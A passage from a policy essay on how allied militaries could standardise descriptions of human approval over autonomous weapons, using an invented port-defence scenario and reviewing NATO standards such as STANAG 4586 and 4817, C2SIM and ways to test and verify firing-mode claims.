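In an undated article, the European Defence Agency, which helps European Union members develop military equipment together, argues for a shared taxonomy based on "autonomy as a function". Armed forces would classify a system by its mission, its environment and its level of autonomy in each task (supervised, collaborative or fully autonomous). The agency expects this to prevent misunderstandings, focus safety assessments and clarify who is responsible. It also wants military and civilian users to share the vocabulary, so that a military drone could one day fit into civilian traffic management.

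The agency's article argues for a taxonomy but does not set one out, and its three terms would need definitions before allies could rely on them. State A could call its battery "supervised" in approval mode, because an officer approves each shot, and also in automatic mode, because an officer is watching.

### Which fields recur and which are missing

The table compares the proposals on six facts the partners at the port need. It leaves out the IEEE framework because that framework covers human decisions across a system's life, not the description of one function in use.

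| Proposal | Function | Human role | Time to intervene | Limits of place and target | Behaviour when the link fails | Holder of the decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuptel and Williams | Yes | Yes | No | Operating environment only | No | Which decisions technology makes, not who permits them |
| Chapter in Williams and Scharre | Yes, with the system's boundary | Yes, including power to cancel | No | Only as factors that affect control | No | No |
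| Scharre and Horowitz | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Stumborg and colleagues | Partly, for each component | Yes | No dimension of its own | Yes | Yes, under loss of command and control | An accountable person at all times, but not which nation |
| European Defence Agency | Yes | Yes, in three undefined grades | No | Mission and environment | No | No |

Every row includes the function and the human role. This agreement is significant because the proposals come from bodies as different as a multinational project, a think tank, a naval research centre and an EU agency. No proposal has a separate field for the time available to intervene, although a crew's right to stop a shot means little without enough time to use it. Only CNA's list gives prominence to the loss of control over a machine.

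None of the proposals covers which nation holds a decision right, which is understandable because most of them describe a weapon that belongs to one state. They also omit the source of the target data during an attack. A single state has little reason to record whose radar found the target, but at the port, the radar's owner determines whether State B has taken part in a shot that nobody approved.

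### A completed form for State A's battery

The illustrative form below combines fields from the published proposals with the fields they lack. No alliance uses it, and all the entries are invented. It describes State A's interceptor battery in automatic mode, as A first offers it to its partners.

| Field | State A's entry |
|---|---|
| Equipment and validity | Battery A-1, software version 4.2. Valid from 18:00 to 06:00, void after any software change |
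| Function | Selects targets that meet preset criteria and launches interceptors at them |
| Source of target data | A's own radar and State B's radar |
| Human role | One officer watches and can cancel each shot. If the officer does nothing, the battery fires |
| Time to veto | 25 seconds from the symbol's appearance to launch, enough for two ten-second checks. No recall after launch |
| Area | Targets in a 90-degree sector seaward of the breakwater, out to 6 kilometres (about 28 square kilometres) |
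| Duration | 15 minutes after each patrol that finds no civilian vessels nearby, then back to approval mode |
| Permitted target types | Attack drones, and small boats moving faster than 15 metres a second |
| Maximum launches | 40 in each 15-minute period |
| If a link fails | If the officer's console loses the launcher, firing stops. If the battery loses the coalition data link, it continues on its own radar |
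| Decision rights | A's battery commander orders automatic mode. A's crew can end it |

State B requires a person to approve every target, and State C allows automatic fire only at objects with nobody aboard. Their officers can now mark the entries on the form they cannot accept.

| Field | State B | State C | Entry that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and validity | Accepts | Accepts | Unchanged |
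| Function | Refuses to support it, since nobody approves the target | Accepts for drones only | Automatic fire at drones, approval for everything else |
| Source of target data | Refuses, since B's tracks would lead to unapproved shots | Accepts | B's tracks for approved shots only |
| Human role | Refuses, since silence leads to a shot | Refuses for boats | In approval mode, no answer means no shot |
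| Time to veto | Irrelevant, since a veto is not an approval | Accepts for drones | 25 seconds, for drones only |
| Area | Accepts | Accepts | Unchanged |
| Duration | Accepts | Asks for a check on aircraft as well as vessels | 15 minutes after a report that no civilian aircraft is within 63 kilometres |
| Permitted target types | Refuses to support automatic fire at any type | Refuses boats | Drones only, and doubtful objects wait for an officer |
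| Maximum launches | Accepts | Accepts | Unchanged |
| If a link fails | Accepts, if B's data are no longer in use | Objects, since its commander could not end the mode | Battery returns to approval mode |
| Decision rights | Wants to control the use of its tracks | Wants its commander to permit the mode | C's commander permits automatic mode and can end it. B can withdraw its tracks |

The entry for duration shows that a time limit suited to one type of target can be wrong for another. State A chose 15 minutes to protect ferries, but once boats are off the target list, the civilians most at risk are in the air. A helicopter at 70 metres a second covers 63 kilometres in 15 minutes. A patrol boat's check for ferries does not rule out a medical flight, so the entry should require a report from air traffic control.

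State C would also want to know how the battery recognises a drone. The attack drones fly at 50 metres a second, but a crewed light aircraft can fly that fast too, so speed alone can't establish that an object is uncrewed. State A could add the object's size on radar to the criteria and send every doubtful case to the officer.

With these changes, two settings let all three states take part. In the normal setting, people approve every target and the battery uses both radars. B's radar detects the drones 200 seconds earlier, which gives the officers 320 seconds instead of 120. In that time, one officer could check 32 drones and two could check 64, which is more than enough for all forty. A's rule permits human approval of every target because it allows automatic fire without requiring it.

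The officers would approve firing on many drones before they came into range, and the battery would launch as each one came within six kilometres. An approval should lapse if the radars lose the drone in the meantime, because the object that reappears might be something else. The battery would also need an officer's approval to fire on a boat, and the officer could ask for the picture from B's camera on the breakwater.

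The other setting is for an attack that leaves too little time to check every drone. If the drones fly low behind a headland and appear only three kilometres away, the two officers have 60 seconds, which is enough to check 12 of them. If C's commander has permitted it, A's battery switches to automatic fire at drones, using only A's radar. B's launchers stay in approval mode, and B's tracks go only to weapons whose crews approve each target.

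This second setting requires State B to accept that a partner's automatic fire without B's help does not break B's rule. If B's government reads the rule as covering every weapon at the port, only the approval setting remains, and 28 drones arrive unchecked. The second setting also requires B's lawyers to decide whether B may use its radar data to direct A's radar toward a drone. A would then find the drone with its own equipment, but perhaps only because of B's data.

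State A also makes a concession. If the battery returns to approval mode whenever the data link fails, an enemy can weaken the port's defence by jamming the link. C's commander could instead let the battery finish its current 15-minute period using its own radar. She would be unable to stop it for up to 15 minutes, during which it could engage only drones in a known area.

### Objections to a form and the replies to them

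A government can fill in a form falsely. State A could write "approval mode" and leave the battery on automatic because it doubts that its officers can keep up. Stumborg and colleagues want systems to log sensor inputs, operators' actions and the results, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Kuptel and Williams recommend that states consider building audit and data retention into such systems to help show compliance with international law. But logs help only after the event, and State A owns its battery's logs. Stumborg and colleagues concede that a disposable uncrewed system may be unable to keep a log.

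Partners can check some entries without A's logs. B's radar can record when and where interceptors launch, which would expose a shot outside the sector. B can also use this record to test the claim that people are approving targets. Two officers who need ten seconds for each check can approve 24 targets in two minutes. If the drones were visible for only two minutes and the battery engaged all forty, then either the battery was in automatic mode or the officers were approving targets without properly checking them. This test would not catch a false entry on a night with only three targets.

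Forms can also go out of date. A software update might change which objects the battery labels as drones while every setting on the form stays the same. The version number and expiry time on the illustrative form let a partner notice this. State A could keep the battery in approval mode until it had tested the new version and issued a new form, with less protection in the meantime. The tests would still cover only some situations because, as Stumborg and colleagues point out, nobody can test every possible configuration of a system whose behaviour is not fully determined in advance.

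Surroundings also change, and CNA includes a dimension on duration and area because a long or distant mission can invalidate the assessment that people made before it began. If the port opens a new helicopter route, the entry of 63 kilometres may need review even though nobody has modified the battery.

The objection that a form describes settings and not what people do is harder to answer. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* argues that the relevant practices take place in many locations and across networked systems, and that the resulting "distributed agency" is more than a straightforward problem to solve. At the port, an approval depends on B's radar operators, the label the data link carries, A's officers and C's commander. A form for the battery covers only part of this. The entry "people decide on every launch" would also have been true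 of the Patriot battery in 2003.

The partners could attach evidence of how approval works in practice to the form. In an exercise, instructors might mix ten friendly aircraft into fifty tracks that the computer labels hostile, and count how many of the ten the officers reject. Approval means more from a crew that rejects nine than from one that rejects two. State A may not want to share a poor score, and a good score holds only for the conditions of the exercise. Kuptel and Williams suggest instead agreeing on procedures for the points where one team's work meets another's, so that each side understands what the other is doing and might do next. A newly formed coalition would not have the years that a standing alliance has to rehearse these procedures.

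Finally, a thorough form may be too long to use under pressure. At ten seconds a question, CNA's full list would take about 94 minutes. Stumborg and colleagues agree that nobody could use every question in every situation. They expect legal and technical advisers to choose the relevant ones during planning, so that commanders have settled most of the answers before an operation starts.

The same division would work for the port. Planners would exchange the full page in the afternoon, and the battery would announce only changes at night, for example "A-1 automatic, drones only, until 02:15". An officer can say that in about five seconds. The short message leaves out what the battery does if its link fails and whose tracks it may use, so it is safe only if everyone who hears it has read the current page.

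## What allied standards already cover, and how more could be agreed

A new coalition would have to design a form like the one for State A's battery before anyone could fill it in. Allies can avoid this by agreeing on the form's fields in peacetime, and NATO has an established procedure for doing so.

### How NATO makes a standard

The rules are in the NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022). Some standards start at the top, for example when heads of government set a priority at a summit, and the responsible committee may not reject such a task. Others start with a proposal, which any interested party may submit. Suppose that State B belongs to NATO and proposes a standard form for weapons that can fire without a person's approval. The proposal would go through these steps:

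1. *Proposal.* B describes the problem, its effect on interoperability, a possible solution and the urgency.
2. *Inquiry.* A committee asks the member states whether they see the need and can spare people for the work. If they agree, it gives a working group the task and appoints a custodian to manage the draft.
3. *Drafting.* The group first looks for a suitable standard from outside NATO, then for a NATO standard that it can modify, then for a civil organisation to write one with. It writes a new standard by itself only if all of these fail.
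4. *Ratification.* Each member state studies the draft and decides what to do about it. It can ratify and apply the standard now or later, in both cases with or without reservations. It can also refuse to ratify, or declare that it is not participating.
5. *Promulgation.* If the answers meet criteria that the committee set beforehand and nobody objects, the Office gives the members ten working days to break silence. If none does, it publishes the standard.
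6. *Use and review.* States report on their own progress in applying the standard, and the committee reviews it at least every five years.

A fast track for urgent needs shortens the deadlines and requires a review within two years, but even in an emergency the committee cannot overrule a member that objects.

Two of the drafting rules would affect B's form. The group could not simply adopt the IEEE framework on human decisions, because it is a white paper, not a technical standard. The group would also have to use NATO's agreed terms, under which State A's battery might count as automated and so not be covered by a form for "autonomous functions". B could avoid this problem by naming the form after what the machine does, which is to fire without a person's approval.

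### What a STANAG binds a state to do

A STANAG records the members' agreement to implement a standard "in whole or in part, with or without reservation". States that ratify it are supposed to comply as far as possible. The committees monitor what states report and can encourage them to do more, but the directive provides no penalty for states that do less. States outside NATO do not ratify STANAGs, but NATO may invite them to apply the standards.

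A state can implement a standard without doing as much as a partner might assume. STANAG 4586, for example, covers the control of drones. Under a draft of its third edition, the NATO Standardization Agency's *Standard Interfaces of UAV Control System (UCS) for NATO UAV Interoperability*, a state has implemented the agreement once it has ordered that new equipment conform to it. The state could truthfully report implementation while all its existing drones still ran the old software. For procedures, the directive suggests that a state ask whether it has put the standard into its doctrine, training and exercises, and whether it applies the standard only in multinational operations. That last option might suit State A, which could keep its own vocabulary at home and use the form only with allies.

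Ratifying B's form would require A only to describe what its battery does, not to have a person approve each target. NATO also has a non-binding instrument, the standardization recommendation, but it would not suit the form because NATO reserves it for equipment practices unrelated to interoperability.

### What the August 2026 catalogue lists

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has posted the August 2026 edition of NATO's catalogue of current standards, which gives their titles and dates. In the part up to STANAG 1485, which is mostly naval, no title refers to a level of human control over a weapon. The closest is ANEP-22 of 1992, on human factors in deciding "automation policy", and no STANAG covers it.

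This result covers only part of the catalogue. It leaves out the later entries, including the 4000 series, which contains the main drone standards. Titles also don't reliably show what a standard contains, since a manual on air warfare could include a rule on who approves fire without mentioning it in the title. Some of the standards are classified.

The same part of the catalogue does list standards for related terms. STANAG 1241 covers the identities that forces assign to the objects they track, and STANAG 1401 covers brevity words, the short expressions crews use on the radio. A shared term for State A's automatic mode would fit alongside these standards.

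### STANAG 4586: flying another state's drone

STANAG 4586 lets one state's control station work with another state's drone. NATO ratified it in 2002, according to Defense Update's *STANAG 4586*. The standard defines five levels of interoperability, which the table applies to an invented case where State B uses State A's drone.

| Level | What B can do | Example at the port |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data indirectly | A forwards a picture of the small boat |
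| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the drone | B watches the live video |
| 3 | Also control the payload, such as a camera | B turns the camera towards the boat |
| 4 | Also control the drone, except for launch and recovery | B flies it to the harbour mouth |
| 5 | Also launch and recover it | B handles the whole flight |

These levels rank how much access a partner has to the drone, not how autonomous the drone is. "Level 4" here means that a partner is flying the drone, while on Sheridan and Verplank's scale it means that a computer recommends one option to a person.

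The draft third edition includes messages for a drone's "stores", which can be weapons or other loads. If the payload is a weapon, a partner with level 3 access might be able to operate it. The main text of the draft does not require a person to approve its release. It also leaves out how skilled operators must be and the concept of operations, the plan for who does what. The scope that GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, gives for the 2017 edition has the same gaps, although levels 3 to 5 assume that a unit other than the drone's own is operating the drone or its payload.

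So the partners have to agree separately on who may approve a shot. A release command from B's control station proves at most that the station sent it. An extra field marked "approved by a person" would help honest partners avoid misunderstandings, but software could fill it in as easily as an officer could.

Standards for the technical side of a handover are more developed. The U.S. Army has expanded its messages based on STANAG 4586 to make handovers more robust and let operators interact with several aircraft at once. When State A passes a loitering munition to State B in flight, messages of this kind could transfer the steering reliably, but B's operator would not learn from them whether A's approval of the target is still valid.

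### STANAG 4817 and the trials in the Baltic

STANAG 4586 covers uncrewed aircraft. A newer project, STANAG 4817, is meant to link the control systems of uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems*, an undated paper written while STANAG 4817 was under development, notes that no promulgated STANAG then covered all three.

NATO official Sean Trevethan outlined the design in *NATO's Digital Ocean* (2025), a presentation to a naval conference in Helsinki. The design has three volumes. One adapts national command systems, another covers command and control between them, and the third covers control of the maritime vehicles. CMRE, NATO's maritime research centre, reports that it is the third volume's lead author. Trevethan's diagram of the data that would pass through the system includes boxes for tasks, control measures, "authorities" and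 "ROE" (rules of engagement).

The last two boxes are the most promising sign in any of these standards, because they suggest that a task could be sent with the authority behind it and the rules that limit it. But the slide only labels the boxes, without defining what a message would contain. "Authorities" might mean the officer who has to approve a shot, or only the headquarters that owns the vehicle.

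NATO's Task Force X Baltic used protocols from STANAG 4817 at sea in 2025. Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (2025) describes how uncrewed vessels sent their data through a NATO command network to Mainsail, a tool that uses artificial intelligence to look for unusual behaviour near undersea infrastructure. The standard gave messages about positions and contacts a common format, so several headquarters could see the same picture. CMRE's *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations* reports that NATO's maritime headquarters received such a picture in a large exercise later that year, and that vehicle control also complied with the standard.

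These trials involved surveillance tasks. They are good evidence that vehicles from different makers can report in one language, but very little evidence about approval to fire, because a shot can't be corrected afterwards the way a contact's wrong position can be corrected in the next report.

Message size would not be a serious obstacle to adding it, but agreeing on what each firing mode means would take time. If partners wanted to report one of four firing modes, one of four results if nobody answers, and the minute at which the mode ends, the first two would take two bits each and the minute would take 11, since a day has 1,440 minutes. Even JANUS, a NATO standard for sending data underwater by sound at only about 80 bits a second, would carry those 15 bits in about a fifth of a second.

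In October 2025, STANAG 4817 was in the last stages of development before ratification. ASTM International (2026), which writes technical standards, announced in February that it would use NATO funding to study which standards are missing for uncrewed surface vessels.

### Orders and limits that software can read

C2SIM is a language for orders and reports that command systems, simulations and robots can all process. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, an international body, published it in 2020 after years of work with NATO research groups. An order specifies which unit is to perform which task, where and when. The task "patrol the harbour mouth from 18:00 to 06:00" can go in the same format to a crewed, uncrewed or simulated boat.

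A rule on approval does not fit easily into this pattern, because it concerns a person who does nothing until a target appears. Users can add vocabulary to C2SIM through extensions, so allies could define a condition such as "fire only after approval by the harbour commander". Every receiving system would need software to enforce it. A robot that does not recognise the condition should reject the task. If it ignores the condition and starts its patrol, the sender is worse off than if no condition had been sent, because the sender wrongly believes that a limit applies.

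Unlike a paper form, a C2SIM order can be tested in a simulation. State B could send a draft order to a simulation of A's boat and see whether it holds fire when nobody answers. The result would be only as reliable as the simulation, which A would probably have to supply.

Don Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, have worked on how to write the limits themselves. They describe a robot's mission as a set of goals, each of which can end in success, in failure, or in an exception because the robot cannot meet a constraint. The plan fixes the next step for each result. This invented plan for an armed, uncrewed boat at the port follows their method:

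| Goal | After success | After failure | If a constraint prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a boat in the patrol area | Go to 2 | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 2. Identify it as an attack boat | Go to 3 | Go to 1 | Go to 5 |
| 3. Obtain the harbour commander's approval | Go to 4 | Go to 1 | Go to 5 |
| 4. Fire once | Go to 5 | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 5. Return to port | End | Stop and signal position | Stop and signal position |

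Five goals with three results each give the plan 15 exits, few enough for a person to check one by one. Software can also check that every exit leads somewhere and that the constraints do not contradict each other. The plan can reach goal 4 only if goal 3 succeeds, so it contains State B's rule in a form that a computer can test before launch. If the commander doesn't answer, goal 3 fails and the boat resumes its patrol.

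The check covers the plan, not the equipment. If the recognition software mistakes a fishing boat for an attack boat at goal 2, the harbour commander receives a false label, much as the Patriot crew did in 2003. The software that steers the boat and fires its weapon must also follow the plan, and a partner cannot confirm that it does by reading the table.

Another way to make a limit auditable is to put it in a separate program that every request to fire must pass. Companies use similar programs to control access to files. When the rules are written in XACML, a language from the standards body OASIS, the program returns "permit", "deny", "not applicable" or "indeterminate" for each request. A battery's rule could deny every launch unless an officer on a list has approved that target within the last 30 seconds. B's lawyers could read this rule without seeing A's targeting software, and a log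 could record which approval released each missile.

Such a program was not designed for weapons. For it to be useful here, the launcher must have no way to receive a command except through it. The partners must also decide what "indeterminate" means when the approval message arrives damaged, and State B needs it to mean "deny".

### What NATO promised in its Autonomy Implementation Plan

NATO's defence ministers adopted an Autonomy Implementation Plan in October 2022. Its public summary lists the results that members want, including "a shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems" and the ability to deploy systems from several states together while managing "different levels of autonomy". NATO also wants common standards and doctrine, regular exercises, and public trust. The summary gives no dates for these aims, no characterisation of autonomous systems, and no scale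 for measuring levels of autonomy.

The plan relies on NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability comes closest to human control. In NATO's 2021 AI strategy, it requires appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. State A's automatic mode could satisfy this, because its crew can stop the battery. The plan applies the principles to autonomous systems that use AI, so a close-in gun that follows rules from the 1970s may not be covered, even though it selects targets and fires by itself.

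NATO created its Data and AI Review Board at the same time, to put the principles into practice. The board first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it planned to finish that year. In July 2024 a revised AI strategy added the aim of an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI.

State B wants to know whether the battery is in automatic mode tonight and whose tracks it is using. A certificate could not show this, though it could show that A's developers had tested the software and considered the law.

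Progress since 2022 has been most visible in exercises such as Task Force X. Agreeing on the shared characterisation looks harder, since NATO researchers found in December 2025 that experts still disagreed about what human control means in practice.

### Software that crossed borders in the AUKUS trials

Australia, Britain and the United States cooperate on military technology through the AUKUS partnership. In April 2023 they tested a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles at Upavon in southern England. They reported that the group detected and tracked military targets, and that the partners exchanged AI models and retrained models while the drones were in flight. In late 2024, during the Maritime Big Play exercises, they jointly operated uncrewed vessels and shared the data the vessels collected. The public accounts come from the governments that ran the trials, and are stronger evidence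 that such exchanges are possible than of how reliably they work.

If State B installs State A's recognition model in its own drone, A's training images determine what the drone labels as an attack boat. The form for A's battery records the source of the target data. To cover exchanged models, it would also need to record the source of the software that interprets those data.

Retraining in flight is even harder to handle because any software change voids the form, so a drone that learns during a mission would no longer have a valid one. Partners could require that a retrained model only assist with searching until someone has tested it, while an approved version continues to identify targets.

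### The dispute over what to standardise first

In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) argue that the Pentagon should quickly choose one layer for sending messages and tasks to autonomous systems and use it everywhere. They declare a commercial interest, as Yamada works for the consultancy Booz Allen and Schaefer for Shield AI, which sells autonomy software. They worry mainly that the American services are developing separate approaches, which might leave their machines unable to communicate in a crisis over Taiwan. International partners with their own standards make the problem harder to solve.

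They point to the internet, which succeeded by standardising how data travel and leaving companies free to innovate above and below that layer. USB did something similar for printers and scanners. They also expect government contracts to shape the market, because companies will build for whichever layer those contracts require.

Yamada and Schaefer's market argument is sound, even though their employers might profit from it. Their comparison with the internet is weaker. The internet's transport protocols deliver data regardless of what they mean, but a tasking message works only if sender and receiver interpret it the same way. If A and B understand "approval" differently, even a perfect message layer will not correct the misunderstanding. Yamada and Schaefer partly accept this, since they also call for shared definitions and for better training to build operators' trust.

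Supporters of agreeing on terms first include Kuptel and Williams, who asked in 2014 for an agreed way to express the level of human control, and the European Defence Agency, which has proposed a taxonomy. Shared terms cost little and can be used over a radio as well as a data link. But governments can argue for a long time over a definition they fear will restrict their weapons, as they have in the Geneva talks. If engineers had to wait for a complete vocabulary, they would build incompatible systems in the meantime.

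The argument for putting assurance first is that a label is useless if the machine doesn't behave as the label describes, so a partner should want tests and certificates before it wants messages. But assurance needs a precise claim to test, and "adequate human control" is too vague for an engineer to design a test.

Allies could sensibly start by agreeing on a few terms for a single function. They could define an approval mode, in which the weapon fires only if a person approves, a veto mode, in which it fires unless a person objects, and a mode that nobody can interrupt. They could then include those modes in a message and test whether each weapon reports its mode and operates as that mode requires. The rest of the vocabulary could follow later. Close air support already follows this pattern.

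### How allies could check a claim about software

Suppose State A claims that its battery never fires in approval mode unless an officer approves. B could watch a test in which the radar presents simulated targets and the officer doesn't answer. If the battery wrongly fires at a fraction *p* of such targets, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, that chance is about 5 per cent. So 300 tests without a launch let B say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fault rate is below 1 per cent.

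With forty drones in a night, a fault rate of 1 per cent would still produce an unapproved launch every two or three nights. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, B would need about 30,000 tests without a fault, which only a simulation could provide. The calculation also assumes that the test targets resemble the real ones. For example, if every test uses one radar, the tests will not reveal a fault that appears only when two radars give conflicting readings.

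B also needs to know that the battery at the port is running the software that passed the test. Engineers can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A could give B the code after the test, and the battery could report its current code each evening for B to compare. But A owns the computer that sends the report, so B has to trust either A or a tamper-resistant chip that signs it. The code also doesn't cover settings that A stores outside the program.

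A may refuse to show B enough for a proper test. Britain and Norway studied a similar problem in nuclear disarmament, where an inspector has to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. They built a device that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. Allies could build a test unit together on the same principle. It would feed B's scenarios to A's battery and report only whether the battery ever fired without approval. This would keep A's software and B's scenarios secret, but both allies would have to inspect the unit before the test.

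None of these methods checks the officers, so exercises with friendly aircraft hidden among the targets would still be necessary.

### Reservations, secrecy and policies that change quickly

Reservations can greatly reduce what a common form commits states to share. The form for State A's battery has 11 fields. If A, B and C each ratified it with reservations on two fields, none of them overlapping, only five fields would remain that all three had promised to fill in. Recording reservations is still useful because other states can plan around them. If A declares in peacetime that it will not share its crew's time to veto, B can prepare for that gap, and perhaps withhold its radar tracks, instead of discovering it at the port.

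The NATO Standardization Office tells drafters to give each document the lowest possible classification and to put secret material in supplements. Allies could follow this approach by publishing the names of the fields and keeping the entries secret. NATO can also approve extracts from its publications for use by states outside the alliance, which would help a coalition that includes Australia or Japan.

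National policies can change several times between two reviews of a standard. The United States, for example, now plans to review its directive on autonomous weapons every year, while NATO may wait five years to review a standard. A standard that contained each state's rule would soon be out of date. One that contained only the fields for describing those rules could last much longer, since a government that changed its policy would only need to update its own entries.

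NATO's navies already keep their agreement on landing helicopters on each other's ships separate from the matrix of ships and aircraft. The agreement listed in the August 2026 catalogue dates from 2017, while the matrix had reached its thirty-sixth version by February 2026. Committees can approve supporting documents like the matrix without asking every state to ratify the standard again. A register of weapons that can fire without approval could work the same way, with a new version whenever a state changes an entry. It would record permanent facts, such as whether a battery has a veto mode, while command posts would exchange each night's settings in messages.

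Minor changes to a standard don't need ratification either. NATO's collection of experimental naval tactics has a covering agreement from 2004 and reached its twenty-fourth version in December 2025, roughly one a year. Navies could use such a publication to try out three words for firing modes before anyone writes a permanent standard. But a change that significantly affects users requires a new edition and a new round of ratification. A word that determines whether a weapon waits for an officer would probably count as significant once crews relied on it.

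NATO's 32 members also don't all have to start together. NATO's definition of a defence standard includes standards written by a group of states, and its drafters must consider these before writing their own. The three AUKUS partners, or Belgium and the Netherlands with their shared air defence, could agree on a form, use it in exercises and then offer it to the alliance. A small group can settle its differences sooner, and its crews would find the unclear fields before anyone asked the other members to ratify the form. Two groups might write different forms, but NATO could reduce that risk by agreeing on the three firing modes first and letting each group experiment with the rest.
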